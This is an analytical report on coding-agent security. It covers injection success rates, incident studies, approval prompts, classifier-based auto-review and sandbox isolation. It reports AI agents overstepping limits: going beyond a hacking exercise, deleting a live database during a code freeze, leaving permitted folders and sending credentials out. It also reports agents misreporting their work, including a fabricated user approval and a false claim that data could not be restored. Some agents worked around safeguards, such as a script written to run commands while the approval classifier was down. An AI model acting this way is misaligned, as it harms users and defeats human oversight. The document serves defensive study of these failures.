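Guo, Liu and colleagues published RedCode, an early benchmark for agents that run code, in 2024. Its main part has 4,050 test cases in Python and Bash, a common command shell. They cover 25 kinds of risk in eight areas, such as file systems and websites. Some cases give the agent risky code to run, and others describe the same operation in plain language. The agents worked in Docker containers, so the researchers could check what had happened there instead of relying on the agents' replies.

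In tests of 19 models in three agent frameworks, agents refused risky operations on the operating system more often than they refused to run code with technical flaws. They also refused less often when given a description of the code than when given the code itself. This is a concern in the spreadsheet case, where the supplier's cell can be in plain English.

RedCode puts the risky request in the user's own message, so it tests whether an agent will do something dangerous when asked, not whether it can tell a supplier's instructions from the finance team's. The models it tested are also more than two years old, so their refusal rates are weak evidence of how current models behave.

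### Injection rates in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on their abilities and risks, gives injection rates for several kinds of task. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Fable is the public version, with more safeguards against misuse. These results are one version old, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors on 9 November.

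Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in which people try to inject instructions into agents, selected a fixed set of 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models and ran them in 37 scenarios. Fable 5.1 followed the injected instructions in 0.1% of single attempts. When an attacker had 15 attempts, the chance that at least one worked was 1.0% overall, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% when the agent operated a graphical interface. The tests did not include Anthropic's safeguards against injection.

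On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Gray Swan apparently tested those models through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards.

The attacks in this collection were not adapted to the models in the comparison. Anthropic leaves out models that the competitors targeted, because models do worse against attacks written for them. A low score therefore shows resistance to attacks that worked on other models. Someone who targets Fable 5.1 specifically may succeed more often.

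For coding, Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its failures. Shade trained on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models. Gray Swan then ran it unchanged against the newer models, so it had not adapted to them, with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, which trained for longer on more varied attacks and again trained on the test scenarios.

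The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios, out of 40, in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models used extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts. "Probes" are a safeguard that inspects tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

| Model | Older Shade, no probes | Older Shade, probes | Stronger Shade, no probes | Stronger Shade, probes |
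|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 looks more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older attacker, but much less robust against the stronger one. An injection rate, even a rate of zero, depends on the attacker as well as the model, so it is close to useless unless the attacker is identified. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6, without safeguards, had resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. Seven months later, the stronger Shade succeeded in about nine out of ten attempts against the newer Opus 5.

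Fable 5.1's figures are also hard to interpret because a classifier for cybersecurity misuse sends some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response in the test with the older Shade, and about 64% in the test with the stronger one. In the second test, every successful attack was on Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. However, the classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like attacks, and Fable 5.1 might not have resisted those.

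Anthropic calls these tests deliberately permissive. Real attackers usually don't know the exact task in advance, and repeated attempts make them easier to notice. These are fair reasons not to read 56.87% as a forecast, but they are weaker for a popular coding agent working on a public project, because an attacker can install the same agent, copy the project and practise in private.

Attacks succeeded less often when agents worked through a screen. Shade made 2,800 attempts to get Fable 5.1 to misuse a graphical interface and succeeded twice, both with and without probes. In Anthropic's browser tests, with ten attempts in each of 110 environments, 2.64% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded in auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that can block the agent's actions. The browser attacks were developed against the older Opus 4.7, so the auto mode result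 only covers attacks that weren't designed to get past it.

In OpenAI's tests, indirect prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 75 times as often as direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red, an attacking model that OpenAI trained through self-play. Indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the other two versions of GPT-5.6. TechRepublic notes that these percentages count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach.

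OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that, for its alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same caution applies to injection tests.

Google has published less. VentureBeat found no absolute attack rates in the Gemini 3 system card, so Gray Swan's result for Gemini 3.7 Flash is more informative about Google's models.

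### How small rates add up

A rate of 0.5% sounds safe for one hostile file. An agent that reads many of them gives attackers many chances, though. If *p* is the chance that one attack works, the chance that it fails is 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.5% and *n* = 200:

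1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 1 − 0.367 ≈ 63%

If each attack has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is about 18%. At 2% per attack, it is about 98%. To keep it below 1%, the agent could follow no more than about one hostile instruction in 20,000. The only rate above for Fable 5.1 that low is the zero in auto mode, and the 1,100 attempts behind it are too few to establish a rate of one in 20,000.

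Here *n* is the number of times the agent encounters hostile text, not the number of turns or tool calls. An agent that runs 200 programs on the team's own files has an *n* of zero for attacks by outsiders.

### Why real attacks are not independent

The formula assumes that every attack has the same chance of success and that attacks are independent of each other. Anthropic's results don't fit those assumptions. With probes on, the older Shade succeeded in 0.39% of its attempts against Opus 5. If each of the 200 attempts per scenario had had that chance independently, at least one would have succeeded in about 54% of the scenarios, or 22 of 40, but this happened in only 11.

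In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat describes, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If the attempts without safeguards had been independent, 20 would have been enough for a 98% chance of at least one success.

The likely explanation is that successes cluster in certain combinations of task and attack, while other combinations almost never work. If 20 finance teams each receive 200 hostile files, and one team's agent runs harmful code 10% of the time while the other teams' agents never do, the average rate is 0.5%. The vulnerable team's agent will almost certainly run harmful code, about 20 times. A randomly chosen team therefore has a 5% chance of its agent running harmful code at least once, far below the formula's 63%.

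A vulnerable team can't tell from the published average that its own risk is higher. Clustering also means that many failures can happen at once. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the wording works on one agent, it will probably work the same day on many others that use the same model and harness.

The formula also doesn't account for attackers learning from earlier attempts. Positive Security's Auto-GPT attack, for example, became reliable after about a day of rewording. A rate measured on the first attempt is a poor guide to the rate after such work. So 63% is best read as an illustration of how a small rate can grow, and a team's real risk could be well above or below it.

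### Harm with no attacker

When an agent does harm without an attacker, the share of hostile files drops out of the calculation, and every run counts.

The total number of runs is known in one case. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%) and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, the task itself involved hacking, and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards were off.

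The rate is far lower in ordinary work. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models, along with test sessions, and found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored model responses. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In another, the classifier that approves commands was down, and a near-final version of the model wrote a script that would run any command added to a text file, so that it could keep working during future outages.

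A long turn can contain hundreds of responses, so the share of turns affected may be higher than 0.01%. The count also includes only what the automated monitoring detects. Still, the 0.01% figure is one of the few published rates that come from actual work and have a known denominator.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines 16,586 issues that users filed on the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding systems, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure during ordinary use, which left 789. The first author and two trained annotators read those and confirmed 547, of which they rated 326 (60%) as high or critical in severity.

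An issue could count under several types of failure. These were the five most common:

| Failure | Issues | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 221 | Told only to add code, an agent changed a configuration file, and the system wouldn't start |
| Destroying data or code | 134 | An agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, the product of 23 days' work |
| Getting around access controls | 100 | An agent left its permitted folder and changed files in another repository |
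| Losing track of earlier context | 89 | An agent relied on an outdated document and tried to overwrite a working production system |
| Reporting work it hadn't done | 86 | An agent said it had undone a change that was still there |

More than 65% of the incidents happened during bug fixing or during setup and configuration. Both tasks involve changing a system that already works, or nearly does. Data loss occurred in 170 incidents and a security breach in 101.

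Not all of these cases involve running harmful code. An agent can break an instruction by editing a file, for example. In one of the costliest cases, a developer asked Claude Code to set up a cloud database for a small dataset, and it chose an enterprise version without checking the price. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill came to $2,400 instead of about $30. Each command was valid and worked as intended, so a filter for dangerous commands probably wouldn't have stopped it.

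Al Hasan and Biswas reviewed 185 papers on the safety of AI-written code and found none that covered destructive operations or agents bypassing access controls.

### The Replit database

The best-known failure that didn't involve an attacker happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service where people build and host applications by talking to an agent. The agent ran unauthorised commands and deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, reported that the agent had also wrongly told him the data couldn't be restored.

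The freeze was only an instruction to the model, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistakes during development would damage only a copy.

OWASP lists the case under supply chain attacks in one document and under rogue agents in another. The second label fits better because no outsider supplied anything.

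### What incident records leave out

The 547 incidents equal 3.3% of the 16,586 issues people filed, but this is not the rate at which agents fail dangerously. People file issues when something goes wrong or they want a feature, so turns that went well aren't counted. Without the total number of turns, we can't tell whether dangerous failures are common or very rare.

The number of incidents is uncertain too. Many users never report a failure, and some never notice it, as with the spreadsheet attack that still produces correct totals. Companies have reasons to keep a breach quiet. The three models that filtered the issues may also have discarded real incidents without anyone noticing, since people read only the 789 issues that remained. A product with many users and a busy public issue page will generate more reports than one whose customers complain by private email, even if both fail equally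 often.

Collections of attacks, by contrast, can overstate how often agents run harmful code, because they often include demonstrations, such as the one against Auto-GPT. A demonstration proves that an attack can work but doesn't show how often attackers have used it. Counts of product vulnerabilities don't measure frequency either, since one flaw may affect millions of runs or none.

Research papers can't yet make up for the missing records. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on agent security. Two-thirds dealt with attacks on a model's input, such as prompt injection, and only three (3.5%) dealt with the security of code execution. The reviewers scored the papers on four aspects of quality, and real-world applicability scored lowest, at 2.9 out of 5. Jha and colleagues surveyed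 142 studies up to August 2026 and found little agreement on terms, what an attacker can do or how to evaluate an attack. Two papers may therefore report different attack success rates for the same agent because one gave the attacker more attempts.

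## Do approval prompts and automatic checks replace review?

Coding agents usually have settings that determine whether a person, a list of rules, another model or nobody checks a command before it runs.

### From asking every time to never asking

The table compares two products, using Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
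|---|---|---|
| Ask about nearly everything | Manual mode asks before most edits, shell commands and network access | The `untrusted` policy asks before any command outside a trusted set |
| Ask unless a rule or boundary allows it | The user can save rules that allow particular commands | The `on-request` policy asks when a command needs to leave the sandbox |
| Let a second model decide | Auto mode | Auto-review |
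| Never ask | `bypassPermissions` runs nearly everything, while `dontAsk` refuses whatever would have needed a prompt | `never` removes the prompts but leaves the sandbox on unless the user also turns that off |

Two modes that never prompt can therefore have opposite effects. On a build server, where nobody can answer a prompt, `dontAsk` lets the agent run only the commands the maintainer listed in advance. `bypassPermissions` would let the same agent run almost any command the model wrote.

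Claude Code has moved furthest towards the second model. Auto mode became the default on individual and Team plans in August 2026, and from version 2.1.283 it is the default on every plan in the terminal and VS Code. Codex sends approval requests to the user by default and offers Auto-review as an option.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) extends the idea from commands to pull requests. The feature is off by default, but if an administrator turns it on, Copilot's approval counts towards the number a project requires. A project that requires one approval could then merge a change that no person has reviewed. New commits cancel Copilot's approval. Claude Code's auto mode is stricter, and by default stops the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved.

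### What an approver sees

Anthropic's documentation shows a typical approval prompt, with a short description, "Run the test suite", and the command `npm test`. The user can answer yes, yes for all similar commands, yes with a switch to auto mode, or no.

An approval prompt for `npm test` doesn't show the script that will run. The project's configuration specifies that script, so someone working on a stranger's project is approving a script they may never have opened, as in the 0DIN demonstration.

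The same thing can happen with code the agent wrote itself. If the finance team's agent sends its whole program to the interpreter in one call, the approver can at least look for an upload. If it saves the program to a file first, the prompt to run that file may show only its name. In a mode that approves edits automatically, nobody will have seen the contents when the file was saved either.

The approver also gets little help in judging why the agent proposed the command. The description shown to the approver comes from the agent's own tool call, so it is only as reliable as the agent. An attacker who influences the agent may be able to shape what the approver sees.

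OWASP treats overwhelmed reviewers as a separate threat, T10 in its catalogue. An attacker exploits the limits of human attention in a system that relies on people to check an agent's decisions. An agent that asks for approval of 150 commands an hour will overwhelm a reviewer even without an attacker.

### How people answer

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic infers that many users approve them without reading them.

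The 97% approval rate doesn't establish that reviewers are bored. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of all commands. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which can't get bored, approves about 99% of the requests it gets.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. That suggests users read the plans, but they can also reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the two rejection rates don't measure the same thing.

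As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands to run without asking. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. It's unclear whether these two figures are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

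Auto-run also becomes more common with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, and that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. That is plausible when an agent is taking a long task in the wrong direction, but the ability to intervene is little use against a program that uploads a folder in two seconds. The common reasons for interrupting were mostly about getting the work done. People supplied missing context or a correction (32%), found the agent slow or excessive (17%), or had enough help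 to carry on alone (7%). Stopping something dangerous isn't among the five most common reasons Anthropic lists, although some corrections may have done that.

### An experiment with a planted command

To test whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew the company was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect.

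The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110.

Fatigue seems to have made people even less likely to refuse dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

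The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Developers using their own machines might read more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary use. But this doesn't obviously explain the fall during a session, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that it would remain even if the lower figure were raised considerably.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. People who choose manual approval may do different work, and the monitoring may flag the two groups at different rates, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the setting.

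### Why a list of permitted commands is weak

A user who is tired of prompts can put safe commands on an allowlist. This works reasonably well for a command that does one fixed thing, but many commands can do more than one thing.

A permitted program may be able to start other programs. Permission to run Python amounts to permission to do anything the account can do. `find`, which searches for files, can also delete them or run commands on them, so Claude Code in Manual mode asks for approval of those uses even if the user has a general rule allowing `find`. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python". It also describes a rule that let Codex start another copy of Codex with no approvals and no sandbox.

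The effect of a command also depends on files and arguments. When a user saves a rule for `npm test`, they approve the text of the command, but the project's files determine what it does. Those files can change after the user saves the rule, and the agent itself may change them.

Lists of forbidden commands can also miss actions they are meant to block, because the same action can usually be written in more than one way. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule blocking a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

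Vendors have fixed some obvious gaps. Claude Code requires permission for each command when several are joined on one line, and it asks before running a command it can't fully parse. Auto mode suspends rules that give blanket approval to an interpreter. These changes help, but the harness still relies on the text of a command to predict what a program will do.

### Asking a second model

A model that checks commands can consider more than their names. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that compares actions with what the user asked for. The classifier doesn't check read-only commands or most edits inside the project folder.

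The classifier first runs a quick yes-or-no check to flag doubtful actions, and the model then reasons about the flagged actions at more length. Anthropic tested the design on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff and on two sets of dangerous actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed (52 cases) | Synthetic data theft missed (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
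| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The longer reasoning removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. "Overeager" here means the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

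The 17% represents about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate is uncertain. Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had been skipping permissions, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what the second model should read. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Text in the supplier's cell therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. However, the classifier's input doesn't always show where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the input doesn't show whether the agent looked the job up or invented it.

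OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that does get relevant tool results and the agent's visible messages. It can trace where a value came from, but hostile text in a tool result may also reach it. It has a narrower job too, reviewing only requests that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as running a command outside the sandbox.

OpenAI illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from its own use of Codex:

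- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven.
- After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

A person would have faced 720 prompts in manual mode, compared with three with Auto-review. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection that involved remote code execution, stolen secrets or uploads. But Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled it, and they don't expect systems of this kind to offer firm guarantees.

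Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products from the company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Comparing each product with and without its checks is more useful. Without checks or a sandbox, 19.03% of attacks on Sol succeeded, so Auto-review was associated with a fall of more than two-thirds. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time without checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

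Auto mode does not stop all injected code, despite the zero in this test. Rehberger's archive attack and Friendly Fire both got past it, although Anthropic's default rules are meant to block running code from outside repositories.

### Analysing the command before it runs

A classifier can give different answers for the same input, and each answer takes time and money. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that applies fixed rules to most commands and uses a model only for borderline ones.

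CARE starts by rewriting a shell command in a standard form, so that odd formatting or encoding is less likely to hide its purpose. It then scores four things: what the command does, which files it touches, whether it matches any of 139 known risky patterns, and how it is constructed. The weighted total is

score = 0.3 × action + 0.3 × files + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × construction

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. Between those limits, it blocks the command if any single piece of evidence is strong enough. Otherwise, it passes the command to a model.

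In one example, a command would have set a script to run when the shell closed. It touched no sensitive files and matched no known pattern, but it scored 0.6 for its action. The total was 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so CARE sent the command to the model, which classified it as dangerous.

The main test set had 549 commands, 220 dangerous and 329 safe. CARE detected 167 of the dangerous commands (75.91%) and blocked three of the safe ones (0.91%). The average delay was 2.32 milliseconds, because only 23 commands went to the model. When the same model checked every command, it detected 67.27% of the dangerous ones, blocked 11.25% of the safe ones and took about 46 milliseconds per command.

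CARE did worse on unfamiliar material. On three other test sets, it blocked between 8% and 13% of safe commands. The researchers also tested it on 600 commands that a model had written in response to malicious requests, using a sandbox to run the ones CARE allowed. CARE reduced the share that ran successfully from 74.83% to 52.50%. Blocking every borderline command, instead of asking the model to judge it, reduced the share to 37.33%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model was too lenient because it had also written the commands.

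CARE receives neither the user's request nor the conversation, so it can't use the user's intent to distinguish theft from a backup. It also checks one command at a time, so it can miss an attack spread over several commands that look harmless separately.

### What the percentages mean in use

About 40% of the commands in CARE's main test were dangerous. The proportion in ordinary work is much lower, which changes the meaning of an alarm. Liu and colleagues give an example with 10,000 commands, of which 1% are dangerous:

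| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 9,810 | 9,900 |
| Total | 166 | 9,834 | 10,000 |

More than half of the commands CARE blocks are safe, even though it blocks fewer than one safe command in 100. If only 10 of every 10,000 commands (0.1%) were dangerous, CARE would catch about eight of them and still block about 91 safe ones. Fewer than one in twelve blocked commands would be dangerous. A person reviewing them would soon learn to expect a safe one, which brings back the problem with approval prompts.

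The false alarms are tolerable if the agent can deal with them itself, and in most cases it could try another way. At 150 commands an hour, 10,000 commands take about 67 hours, so 90 false alarms come to about 1.35 an hour. The 24 dangerous commands that get through are harder to accept, since one may be enough to delete the contents of a folder or send them to a stranger.

### When a prompt is worth having

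Approval prompts are still useful because a person can know things that a rule or a classifier can't, such as whether the team has changed its mind since the request, or whether the supplier on the screen is the one it stopped using last year. But it is hard to get people to apply that knowledge to a prompt that looks like the previous 50.

Prompts therefore work best when they are rare and concern something irreversible. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At 150 actions an hour, that would mean about one prompt an hour, which a person could easily take two minutes to review. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of tool calls and will be too low for some kinds of work, but even several prompts an hour would be manageable.

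Making approval prompts rare isn't enough. Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Prompts also have to describe the action in terms the user can judge. For example, an accountant can answer "Send these four files to this address?" but not "Run `python totals.py`?"

Claude Code users can require a prompt for particular commands even in auto mode, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Codex always asks for approval before using an outside tool that declares an action destructive, but when Auto-review is on, a model may answer the request instead of a person.

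A person or an automatic check still has to recognise an irreversible action before it happens, and that action can be easy to miss, such as an upload on line 40 of a program that otherwise adds up invoices. By default, Codex runs the program in a sandbox that blocks the network connection whether or not anyone has noticed the upload. The agent has to ask before it can try again outside the sandbox.

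## How far does a sandbox limit the damage?

Operators use a sandbox on the assumption that hostile code will sometimes run. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* explains that generated code can use whatever files, credentials and network access its environment has, so the operator decides in advance what any program the agent writes can reach.

The alternative to a sandbox is to filter out dangerous code before it runs. NVIDIA's security testers examined the filter in PandasAI, the library behind NVIDIA's analytics workflow. They got past it using functions from other libraries that the permitted libraries had loaded. In July 2024, PandasAI's maintainers released a fix that stopped the demonstrated attack, but by November the testers had shown that other ways past the filter remained. The maintainers later provided an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA still considers filters useful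 as an extra layer, but not as the main protection.

A sandbox can stop harmful actions that checks on the model's behaviour miss. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to send cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would have found nothing unusual. A sandbox that blocked access to the credentials or to the outside address would have stopped the transfer.

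### Four kinds of isolation

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls files, memory and devices, and programs make requests to it through system calls. If hostile code can exploit a flaw in the host's kernel, it may escape any restrictions the kernel enforces. Types of sandbox therefore differ mainly in how directly the code inside can reach the host's kernel.

| Type | What it shares with the host | Approximate start-up time | Known weaknesses |
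|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions, such as bubblewrap on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS | The kernel, and whatever files the rules expose | 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Kernel flaws, and rules that allow too much |
| Container, such as Docker | The kernel, and any folders the operator connects | 300 ms | Kernel flaws, and errors in the software that sets up the container |
| Container with a separate kernel layer, such as gVisor | A small part of the kernel, because gVisor handles most system calls itself | 200 ms | Flaws in gVisor, and slow file access |
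| Small virtual machine (microVM), such as Firecracker | The hardware, through software that runs the virtual machine | 100 ms | Flaws in that software |

The start-up times come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which presents a rival process sandbox that starts in about 6 ms. Starting a new Docker container for each of 150 commands an hour would add 45 seconds of delay per hour. That is noticeable but small compared with the time spent waiting for the model, which took 0.5 to 3 seconds per response in a healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents* (2026). Loading a program's packages and data can take much longer than starting an empty sandbox. *Readie* (2026) tries to shorten this wait by preparing snapshots in advance.

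*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products: one ordinary container, one based on gVisor and three microVMs. The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws over the two years the paper covered. Any of these that an ordinary program can trigger also applies inside an ordinary container. gVisor puts most of them out of reach. In a microVM, an attacker may be able to exploit the virtual machine's own kernel but would still have to break out of the virtual machine.

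The isolation software has flaws too. Of 16 recorded flaws in runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, 13 involved an escape. The worst effect on the host from gVisor's three recent flaws was an information leak, and its only recorded escape to the host dates from 2018. MicroVMs have few recorded flaws, but in 2026 two of the programs that run them, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, each had a published flaw that might let code escape. A third, libkrun, had no published flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov don't count this in its favour, because the most likely explanation is that nobody has looked hard enough.

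Even a well-designed sandbox needs updates. In May 2026, the microVM product arrakis still installed a version of Cloud Hypervisor chosen in February 2025. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had released 12 newer versions since then, two of which fixed serious flaws. Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, installed up-to-date software by default.

Process restrictions are harder to compare with the other types. *SideKernel* (2026) points out that many coding agents' sandboxes share the host's kernel, and argues for microVMs, but does not establish how Seatbelt compares with microVMs.

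For many teams, the type of isolation may matter less than the rules they add to it. Anthropic says that gVisor and the virtual machine software in its products have been reliable, but that its own program for filtering network traffic failed.

### Why file and network limits are both needed

If a sandbox restricts only file access, a program can't open files outside its permitted folders, but it can send everything in those folders to any address on the internet. It can also download additional hostile code or connect to other machines on the office network.

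If a sandbox limits only network access, the program can't send anything itself, but it can change any file the account can. For example, it could alter a script that the user's terminal runs on opening. The terminal is outside the sandbox, so the script would run with full network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* therefore argues that a sandbox needs limits on both network and file access.

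### The supplier's spreadsheet under four set-ups

Suppose the finance team's agent has followed the instructions in the supplier's cell and written a program that adds up the invoices and then does what the supplier wants. The working folder contains a settings file with the password to the team's accounting system, because the agent sometimes looks up suppliers there.

In this example, the file limits let the program read and write only the working folder, apart from the system files that Python needs. The network limits allow connections only to the accounting system. The table describes a sandbox with no flaws.

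| Set-up | Send files to the supplier | Change the laptop outside the folder | Use the accounting system | Report false totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sandbox | Any file the accountant can open | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File limits only | Files in the working folder | Not directly | Yes | Yes |
| File and network limits | Only through the accounting system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both limits, no stored credentials | No | No | No | Yes |

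Without a sandbox, the supplier can take the payroll file from a shared drive and leave a program that runs every morning. File limits protect the shared drive, but the supplier still gets the other suppliers' invoices and the accounting password, and can use the password later from its own computer. The word "directly" is in the table because the program can also contact other software on the laptop. For instance, AutoGen Studio ran commands that arrived over a local connection.

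Network limits stop the upload and keep the program from sending the password out. However, the program can still log in to the accounting system and change the supplier's bank details, so that the next payment goes to a different account. If suppliers can log in to the same system, the program might also attach stolen invoices to a record that the hostile supplier can open.

In the last set-up, the team removes the password and exports the supplier list in advance. The program can then read, change or delete only the files in the folder. If those are copies, the team can replace them. The program could still lower a competitor's total or overstate what the team owes the hostile supplier.

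### What Claude Code and Codex restrict by default

The table follows Anthropic's *Sandboxing* and OpenAI's *Sandbox*, which describe the products' built-in sandboxes on a user's own machine.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| When the sandbox applies | After the user turns it on with the `/sandbox` command | Automatically, in the default permissions mode |
| What commands can change | The working folder and its subfolders | The working folder and temporary folders, apart from some protected settings |
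| What commands can read | Nearly the whole computer, unless the user excludes files | The user can make chosen files unreadable, such as those holding secrets |
| Network access | Claude Code asks before connecting to a new domain | Off, so the agent has to ask for it |

*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, likewise found in July that Claude Code's sandbox was optional. It rated Codex's sandbox the most substantial and found none in Mistral Vibe.

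Claude Code has broad read access by default, so a hostile program could read the user's login keys, and only the network limits would stop it from sending them to the attacker. A user who blocks access to the home folder but allows access to the project folder has a second layer of protection if the network limits fail.

The sandbox may also be off when the user thinks it is on. If it can't start, for example because a package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it. An administrator can make Claude Code refuse to run them instead. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission process. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's approval could get a command run this way. Users can turn off these retries.

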